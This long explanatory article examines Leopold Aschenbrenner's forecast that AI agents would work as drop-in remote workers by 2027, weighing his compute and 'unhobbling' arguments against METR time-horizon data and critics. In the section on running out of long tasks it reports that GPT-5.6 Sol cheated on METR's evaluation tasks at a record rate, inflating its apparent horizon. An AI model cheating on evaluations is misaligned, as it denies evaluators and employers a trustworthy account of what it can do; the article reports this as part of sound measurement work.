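# The forecast that AI agents would work as drop-in remote workers by 2027

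## What did the forecast say?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* forecast that AI systems would work as drop-in remote workers by about 2027. A company could take on such a system roughly as it takes on an employee who works from home, by giving it an account, introducing it to the team and assigning it work, without changing anything else. The forecast is one step in a longer argument about the coming decade of AI, which goes on to predict machines far more intelligent than people and a government project to build them. This step is the easiest for outsiders to check because it has a date and describes something a company could buy.

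Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian at nineteen, according to *The New Atlantis* (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). He then worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. OpenAI regarded this as a leak of sensitive information. He released the essays on June 4 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024) and launched an investment firm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the same time. The essays run to 165 pages and, by Axios's count, 50,000 words (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general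 knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

Aschenbrenner has invested on the basis of his view of AI ever since. His fund grew from $100m to $40bn, then lost most of it in July 2026 when its chip stocks collapsed, according to the *Hindustan Times* article *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. By August it had made a new $400m bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of its largest holdings is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. None of this settles whether the forecast is right, since a fund can collapse over memory-chip prices even if its manager is right about software agents. He has not retreated from his view. In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, which Mint describes in *From Nvidia to gold*, he expects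 Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research work by November 2027.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A chatbot's answer may take a few hundred steps. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Context windows had grown quickly by the time Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, lists about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3, 32,000 for GPT-4 at its release and more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

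An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file, gets the result back as more text, and then writes the next command, until the task is finished or the attempt fails. The scaffold is the ordinary software that carries out the commands, stores notes and feeds the results back to the model.

Scaffolds can improve a model's performance a good deal. Aschenbrenner's example is SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering problems. He reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of them by itself and between 14% and 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early programming agent. He called changes of this kind "unhobbling" because they let a model use abilities it already has. He expected the chatbots of 2024 to become colleagues after a few more such changes, which would improve their knowledge of their workplace, their ability to do long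 tasks and their use of a computer.

### Five claims

Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that he expected that process to end with "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". The agent would be "onboarded like a new human hire", message colleagues on Slack (a workplace chat program), use the company's software and make pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that other programmers review). Given a big project, it would complete the equivalent of weeks of human work on its own. He added that these systems would be able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs", by which he meant any job that a person could do remotely.

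That is at least five claims, and some could come true without the others.

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes after arrival, who hasn't read any of the company's documents or old messages or spoken to anyone. That employee is little use on the first morning but quite useful a month later. He claimed that an agent could make the same progress from the same materials, perhaps just by holding them all in a very long context window. Testing this requires comparing the agent's early work with its later work, because an agent that does equally good work on its first and thirtieth days may be worth paying for but hasn't learned about the company.

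Computer use seemed to him the most straightforward part. The agent would join Zoom calls, look things up online, write emails, read shared documents and use the same applications as everyone else. But an agent can also reach a program through a connection that engineers have built for machines, without any screen or mouse. An employer may not care which route the agent takes if the work gets done, but the difference matters at a company with an old or home-made program that has no such connection. A real drop-in worker would have to be able to use that program anyway, as a human hire does.

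The "weeks" in the claim about weeks-long projects refer to how long a person would take, not how long the agent would. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. That makes 240,000 tokens a week, so a project that takes someone a month comes to nearly a million, which a model might produce in far less than a month. He gave no success rate. The sensible reading is a rate that an employer would accept from a competent employee, since an agent that failed at half of its month-long projects would not keep a job. The forecast also said the agent would work "independently", but it described an agent that talks to its colleagues. Asking them questions therefore can't count as failure, though needing them to repair the plan or redo the work should.

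The claim about all remote jobs is the most demanding of the five, and Aschenbrenner did not make it consistently. He defined AGI as a system that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs, meaning the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Kannegieter took him to mean complex knowledge work in general, done at or above the human level. If agents at the end of 2027 can do everything an AI engineer does but still do an accountant's work badly, that would satisfy his definition of AGI and refute his claim about remote jobs.

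Finally, Aschenbrenner expected the remote worker to be "dramatically easier to integrate" than earlier AI systems. He thought companies would have to do a lot of tedious work to use those earlier systems, changing their workflows and building infrastructure before they saw any benefit. The remote worker would need much less of this, so he expected its economic value to arrive rather suddenly. This claim depends on the others, because an agent that can't learn the company's ways or handle its software isn't drop-in if somebody has to build something around it.

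Aschenbrenner attached no tests to any of this. The observations in the table are ones that an employer or a researcher could actually make.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It learns a workplace | With the documents, messages and conversations that a new employee gets, the agent does clearly better work after a month than on its first day | Its work stays level, or improves only when engineers rewrite its instructions |
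| It uses a computer as a person does | With an ordinary staff account, it handles a normal day's calls, mail and programs about as dependably as a colleague | It often fails in common programs, or manages only those with a special connection |
| It finishes weeks-long projects alone | Over many real projects of that size, its results pass the usual review about as often as a competent employee's | Success falls away as projects get longer, or people regularly have to rescue the work |
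| It can do basically all remote jobs | Agents can carry whole jobs in a broad sample of remote occupations | Some large group of remote jobs remains in which they can do only parts |
| It is far easier to integrate than earlier AI | Ordinary companies get useful work from it within weeks and change little about how they operate | The companies that benefit are the ones that first rebuilt their processes |

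### The deadline

*Situational Awareness* gives the 2027 date in passages around its sentence about the drop-in remote worker, not in the sentence itself. In one, Aschenbrenner says that "by 2027" readers will have something closer to a coworker than to a chatbot. In another, he adds up the progress he expects in the four years after GPT-4, "by the end of 2027", including the step from chatbot to remote worker.

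December 31, 2027 is a fairer deadline for his forecast than January 1, even though "by 2027" literally means before the year begins. His calculation explicitly runs through the end of 2027, and he uses the same limit when he discusses the automation of AI research.

He also sketched a slower path in the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He conceded that the last part of an AI researcher's job might be hard to automate, and that the first systems might almost replace an engineer but still need some human supervision. On this schedule, a prototype of the automated engineer arrives in 2026/27, with blind spots but already speeding up work by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Systems that can automate more than 90% of AI research follow in 2027/28, though some human bottlenecks remain. Progress does not reach ten times the old pace until 2028/29.

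A defender of the forecast could point to this passage if 2027 ends with agents that are very good but still need watching. A critic would naturally reply that it helps little, because the passage concerns one occupation and the forecast's claim covers nearly all remote jobs. The passage is mainly useful as an earlier checkpoint. If the slower path is right, engineers at AI companies should already be working markedly faster.

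### How sure was he?

Aschenbrenner gave no probability. He first calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and later in the same chapter he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027". Soon after that, he warns that the error bars are large.

He warned that progress might stall if developers, who were running out of internet text to train on, found no way around the shortage. Language models might then end up only about as important as the internet. He also wrote that long-running trends might break, and that progress could be faster than he expected if someone found a simple way to let models work on a problem for much longer.

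One of his caveats was that unhobbling might not go far enough, which would leave the world with "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". An expert chatbot could answer a specialist's question better than most specialists, but a person would still have to divide the job into questions, supply the background, check the answers and put the pieces together. Such a system might get top marks in every exam and still fail the tests for onboarding and long projects, so high exam scores wouldn't show that the forecast had come true.

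In an addendum to the same chapter, he made a looser prediction that the single most likely year for AGI falls later in this decade, and said that reasonable people can disagree about the median. He added that if the rapid growth of computing and investment did not produce AGI within five to ten years, it might be a long way off. The forecast for 2027 could therefore prove wrong at the end of that year without yet disproving his broader outlook.

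### Existing, on sale, or doing someone's job

An AI company could have a drop-in remote worker for months before selling it, and the product could be on sale for years before it replaced many employees. Aschenbrenner wrote mostly about ability, saying that the systems "will be able to" do the jobs. But he also described an agent that joins "your company", which would require it to be on sale. He gave no date by which employers would have replaced their staff, and he said that public choices or regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law. In the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he went further and suggested that rules might keep human doctors and lawyers in their jobs even after AI systems had become much better at the work.

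Steady employment in hospitals and law firms at the end of 2027 would be weak evidence for or against the forecast. A laboratory demonstration would provide some evidence of what agents can do, but it wouldn't show how easily they fit into a business, which only customers can find out.

Aschenbrenner's forecast allows for slow adoption, but his claim that agents will be easy to integrate limits how slow it can be. If companies can simply drop agents in, their use should spread quickly once they are on sale in fields with no licensing rules and few legal obstacles, such as marketing or most software development. If capable agents go on sale and companies in those fields still spend years reorganising before they get much out of them, his claim about integration will have been wrong, even though he was right about what the agents can do.

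## Why was it expected by 2027?

Aschenbrenner extrapolated the date from past progress. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences, and in 2023 GPT-4 could pass high-school exams. He estimated the inputs behind that improvement, projected them forward four years, and concluded that a second jump of about the same size was likely by the end of 2027. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so he thought the next jump would probably lead to models that outperform people with doctorates. He expected "unhobbling", which means removing the limitations that keep models from using their full abilities, to turn these models from chatbots into coworkers.

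### Five orders of magnitude

He calculated in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and two are a factor of a hundred. Developers can improve a model by using more computation ("compute") to train it, or by finding algorithms that get the same result with less. "Effective compute" combines the two, so ten times the compute with algorithms ten times as efficient is an increase of 2 OOMs.

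Aschenbrenner estimated that OpenAI used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, and that better algorithms added another 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected 2 to 3 OOMs from bigger computing clusters and 1 to 3 from algorithms, or 3 to 6 in total. His best guess was about 5, a factor of 100,000.

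That guess is a little above the trend he relied on. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an OOM a year, which gives 4 OOMs over four years. Reaching 5 OOMs takes something extra, such as a cluster costing over $100 billion, which he called plausible. He thought a cluster costing tens of billions was very likely.

A bigger weakness is that he never said how many orders of magnitude a remote worker needs. He projected four years ahead because about four years separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, but his arithmetic doesn't show that four years is enough to reach the required ability. At his own trend rates, if a remote worker needed one more order of magnitude, it would arrive about a year later.

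He also thought the remote worker might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4. If so, this forecast depends mostly on unhobbling, and the 100,000-fold increase matters less than it seems.

### From chatbot to coworker

There was good evidence in 2024 that unhobbling could make a large difference. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the bare GPT-4 model scored 5% on its set of tasks for agents. OpenAI's released version scored 20%, and further training, tools and a better scaffold raised the score to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner also cited a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which found that such techniques typically improved results on many tests by as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute would.

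Leopold Aschenbrenner thought models still needed onboarding, computer use and the ability to do long tasks before they could serve as remote workers. He argued that a long context window could handle onboarding, and cited Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials placed in its window. He expected computer use to follow once models could handle images as well as text.

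The remaining change was to let models work on a problem for much longer. This takes test-time compute, the computation a model uses on a task after training. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, and he asked what would happen if a model could use millions. He answered with a table that converts tokens into human working time at his rate of 100 tokens a minute. The third column below applies that rate exactly.

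| Tokens of reasoning | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | Example at 100 tokens a minute | Increase in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 500 tokens: 5 minutes | None (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 3,000 tokens: 30 minutes | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 24,000 tokens: 4 hours | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 240,000 tokens: 40 hours | 3 OOMs |
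| Millions | Multiple months | 2 million tokens: about 8 weeks | 4 OOMs |

The arithmetic is correct, but the rate of 100 tokens a minute is a rough guess at the speed of a person's inner monologue, and people do a lot of thinking without words. The more important assumption is that a model's millionth token is as useful as its hundredth. A person usually knows more about a task after a month of work than on the first day, but the models of 2024, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged, strayed from the task or got stuck.

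### The lesson from Hex

To estimate how much this extra thinking might help, Aschenbrenner used a result from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to be the first to connect their own two sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and searching a larger tree takes more test-time compute.

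Jones found that training compute and test-time compute could substitute for each other. A model with 10 times the training compute could play equally well with about 15 times less search. Since 15 is about 10 to the power 1.2, 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute was equivalent to about 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute. Aschenbrenner supposed that something similar might hold for language models. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is 4 OOMs of test-time compute, which would then equal about 3.3 OOMs of training compute (4 divided by 1.2). He rounded this to 3 and compared it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

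The trade between training compute and test-time compute might carry over to other fields. Jones had expected test-time compute to be a poor substitute for training compute, and explained the result by noting that training has to prepare a model for every position it might meet, while a search only has to deal with the current one. The same difference applies when a model works on a programmer's bug or a lawyer's contract.

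The numbers are much less likely to apply elsewhere. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, or 2.7 OOMs, so Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs are well outside the range tested. Even within that range, each model's gains levelled off as its search grew. Jones also warned that the smooth relationship between compute and performance might be peculiar to Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) gives some support to that warning, because playing strength in its Connect Four and Pentago experiments grew considerably more slowly with training compute than in Jones's Hex data. That result doesn't show how much search helps in those games, but it suggests that a constant from one game is a poor guide to office work.

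### Reasoning models arrive

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, three months after the essays came out. Reasoning models generate a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to good results more likely. Problems in mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the answers. In the process, the models learn to notice mistakes, go back and try something else.

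This was a success for Aschenbrenner, who had suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search for solutions. He was less consistent about how hard it would be. In the main text he wrote that relatively small algorithmic improvements might be enough, but in a footnote that better described what followed, he said the skill would need "a new kind of training", because the internet has hardly any records of everything a person thought during a month-long project.

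The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, that the number of tokens an AI system generates per task had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. By then METR was letting agents use many millions of tokens in a single attempt, the amount in the bottom row of Aschenbrenner's table. If the table's conversion of tokens into working time were right, those agents should have been doing months of work.

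### Do tokens turn into working time?

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and allowed it 32 million tokens per attempt. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that is more than two and a half years of full-time work. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. It used its budget productively, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million tokens, or almost five months of work at the same rate. METR also tried two software projects that it thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours each. The model and an earlier version of it made a combined five attempts at each project, and all of them failed.

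The comparison is rough because a scaffold feeds an agent's whole history back to it at every step. The agent therefore reads far more than it writes, and any token count that includes this reading exaggerates how long the model has been reasoning. METR also says that its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model than with others, and that absolute token counts compare poorly between models. These figures therefore can't be used to convert a human minute into a particular number of tokens.

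The levelling off is harder to dismiss because it appears within the runs of a single model. METR (2026) also found that raising the budget of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million tokens to 32 million, with the Claude Code scaffold, barely changed the length of task it could manage. Ord points out that an eight-hour task costs an employer about eight times as much as a one-hour task, and the employee gets it done, whereas every agent he looked at reached a point where more spending brought almost no improvement. METR has since proposed a measure based on this difference, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent for the same money. The early results were underwhelming, though they didn't include the newest models.

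In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 ordinary programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench test. Experts had already estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer. Problems with longer estimates tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. About 11% of the problems estimated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem estimated at under 15 minutes.

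Using more tokens didn't reliably improve the work, either. Bai and colleagues found that when the same model tried the same problem four times, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then stopped rising. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files, much as a person who is stuck might, and a person's hours spent that way would still be logged as work.

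This doesn't test the whole table. Almost all the problems in SWE-bench Verified take a person less than four hours, and the experts only sorted them into broad bands, so the relationship might be stronger across tasks ranging from minutes to months. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, also gives evidence that the steps in the table are unequal. It found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time it takes a person goes from about 2 to 30 minutes, and rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Early progress up the table would have made the rest look easier than it is.

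Agents have nevertheless kept improving, and METR has since estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Longer runs are only part of the reason. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attributed the progress up to early 2025 mainly to greater reliability and better error recovery, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified with 30% fewer thinking tokens at the same setting.

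The forecast depended on when models would learn to use millions of tokens coherently, and neither the table nor the Hex result provides an estimate of that. One reasonable reading is that Aschenbrenner never expected tokens alone to be enough and was describing what a model could do once it had learned to use them. On that reading, the table adds very little to the forecast, because a model that uses a million tokens as well as a person uses a month can do a month's work by definition.

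### What the critics said in 2024

Some readers complained at the time that Aschenbrenner had put numbers on everything except the most important part, unhobbling, which he had conceded was the hardest of his categories to quantify. The idea was also difficult to refute, because he could attribute any failure of a model to some remaining hobble. The best reply is that the gains on METR's tasks were actually measured, and that reasoning models soon brought another large gain. But past gains, however large, don't show how many more are needed or when they will come, so I think the objection to the date still holds, even though those readers underestimated the method.

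Others doubted the onboarding step. People who used the long context windows of 2024 for programming found them less helpful than they had hoped, because the models couldn't keep track of what they were doing. Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that long context and long reasoning had to arrive together. Reasoning models did make better use of the material in front of them, and scaffolds can now summarise the earlier part of a run when the window fills up, so that the agent can carry on. But Aschenbrenner also noted that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, and that models had no equivalent. Without one, being able to read more may not be enough for agents to get to know a workplace.

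The doubt about reasoning has held up worst. To sceptics in 2024, the gap between a chatbot and an agent looked hard to close, and telling a model to produce far more tokens while staying on track seemed only to restate the problem. Kannegieter went further, arguing that language models could not reason at all. He wrote that tools wouldn't help because a model would still have to judge which one to use, and that breaking a problem into steps wouldn't help unless the model could find the right steps. Part of his evidence was ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best system had scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original version. Reinforcement learning turned out to be a way to teach models to find the right steps.

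Kannegieter had a better point about where such training would work. Aschenbrenner had taken encouragement from AlphaGo, the program that first imitated expert Go players and then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself. Kannegieter answered that every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, but most tasks offer no such signal to learn from. This fits what happened with reasoning models, whose first large gains came in mathematics and programming, where a developer can check a million attempted proofs or programs automatically. Judging a marketing plan automatically is much harder, and the company that commissioned it may not know for a year whether it was any good.

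Kannegieter also argued that if an AI researcher invented even a small share of its findings, it would build further work on them until the whole project was useless. An agent that runs its own code can catch some of its errors, an advantage over the chatbots he was writing about. But it has no comparable check on false statements in a report, and in a project lasting weeks, a lot of later work can come to rely on them.

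## How long a task can agents finish alone?

METR comes closest to directly testing the claim about weeks-long projects. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The best models' horizons grew from under four minutes in March 2023 to at least 16 hours three years later. METR's newest results reportedly put the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at about a working week. If that pace holds, agents should manage month-long tasks at a 50% success rate well before the forecast's deadline, and at 80% around the deadline. But these figures come almost entirely from tidy software tasks, and agents do worse on messier work.

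### How METR measures it

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to find a fact that a web search will turn up. Longer ones involve writing software or training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

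METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person took 2 hours and another took 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8.) Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

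The model then makes six separate attempts at each task inside a scaffold. Software and human reviewers check the attempts for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results. If p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. At 50% success, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time t at which log₂ t = α/β. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is about 1.39, so log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β, which gives a shorter time.

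METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, is at least 16 hours for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, it is about 5.2 times the second, and the slope β of the logistic success curve is roughly 0.59. Each doubling of task length would then cut the model's odds of success by about 44%.

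A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, including tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those.

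The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can keep working, a misreading that one of the method's main developers tried to correct for METR (2026). Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. In a long task, the later steps depend on what happened in the earlier ones, as when each fix to a complicated program reveals another fault. Some month-long office projects are bundles of short jobs. An agent with a horizon of a few hours could finish those if somebody divided them up, but Aschenbrenner's remote worker would have to do that itself.

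### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR (2026) published most of the earlier figures in this table with Time Horizon 1.1. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
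| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, or one doubling every 4.4 months. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time is now usually rounded to four months.

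The speed of progress has surprised people who work on these measurements. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her median forecast for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of her forecast.

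The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when METR changed its set of tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and affected earlier models less. The January figures in the table predate it.

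The human times are another source of error. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's people were unusually fast or slow as a group, by about as much as one person differs from another. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

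Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, so Witkin's objection weakens the claim that a model has reached 16 hours more than the claim that horizons double every few months. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it was.

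A developer can also raise its model's horizon without making the model much better at software in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer that trained its model on similar problems could have raised the model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

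### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do to estimate the model's time horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

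The problem was already visible in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee points out that this makes it hard to tell whether progress really sped up in early 2026. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about 15 months.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that METR only seemed to have run out of long enough tasks because it was measuring the horizon at 50% success. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was about three hours, and METR had plenty of longer tasks. That's a good reason to pay more attention to the 80% figures, but they are also uncertain. One participant in the discussion below *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* thought that estimates of the 80% horizon currently depend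 very heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR (2026) published its findings after OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed and approved them. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it counted the cheating attempts as successes, the horizon rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

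METR also made an estimate that excluded the cheating attempts. This removed the data for several of the longest tasks and left an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. The upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if each doubling takes four months. The lower figure is the better guide for a forecast about employees, because an employer wouldn't accept a faked result as finished work. That figure may still understate what the model could have done honestly.

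METR avoided the ceiling by setting a task with no end point when it measured agents' expenditure horizons, the budgets above which a person is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each further 1% gain in speed. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, which would pay a person for 22 hours at METR's assumed rate. On this task, even the best of the six models therefore lost its advantage at a budget that buys well under a working week of human labour, though the estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

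### From hours to weeks

Aschenbrenner wrote of "weeks" of work, which means at least one 40-hour week and more naturally a working month of 160 hours. If task length doubles every four months, agents would go from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to 40 hours in about 5 months (1.3 doublings) and to 160 hours in about 13 months (3.3 doublings). Starting from 3.1 hours at 80% success, they would reach 40 hours in about 15 months (3.7 doublings) and 160 hours in about 23 months (5.7 doublings).

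The table counts from March 2026, when METR tested the model, and shows when each horizon would arrive at different rates.

| Doubling time | 40 hours at 50% | 160 hours at 50% | 40 hours at 80% | 160 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 3.6 months | August 2026 | March 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | August 2026 | April 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
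| 196 days | December 2026 | December 2027 | March 2028 | April 2029 |

At 50% success, agents would reach a time horizon of one working month by the end of 2027 even at the slowest growth rate. At 80% success, they would reach it in time at the two fastest rates, two months late if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than a year late at the long-run rate. If the starting horizons were all off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates would move about five months earlier or later at the four-month doubling rate.

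METR has since published a result that tests the table's first column. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presents evidence from an updated task suite. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the week-long figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figures, it arrived within about a month of the date in the table.

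That is a real but limited success for the projection, because METR had to change its tasks to get the result. The result also allows a second estimate for the last column. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that curves with the same β for every model fit METR's data better than curves with separate ones. With a common β, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is also the same for every model. If Mythos Preview's ratio of 5.2 applies to Astra, then Astra's 80% horizon is a little under 8 hours, and a 160-hour task at 80% is 4.4 doublings away. Counting from September 2026, that gives October 2027 at 89 days per doubling, which is before the deadline, and January 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, which is after it.

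All these dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit several kinds of growth, which would diverge considerably by the end of 2027.

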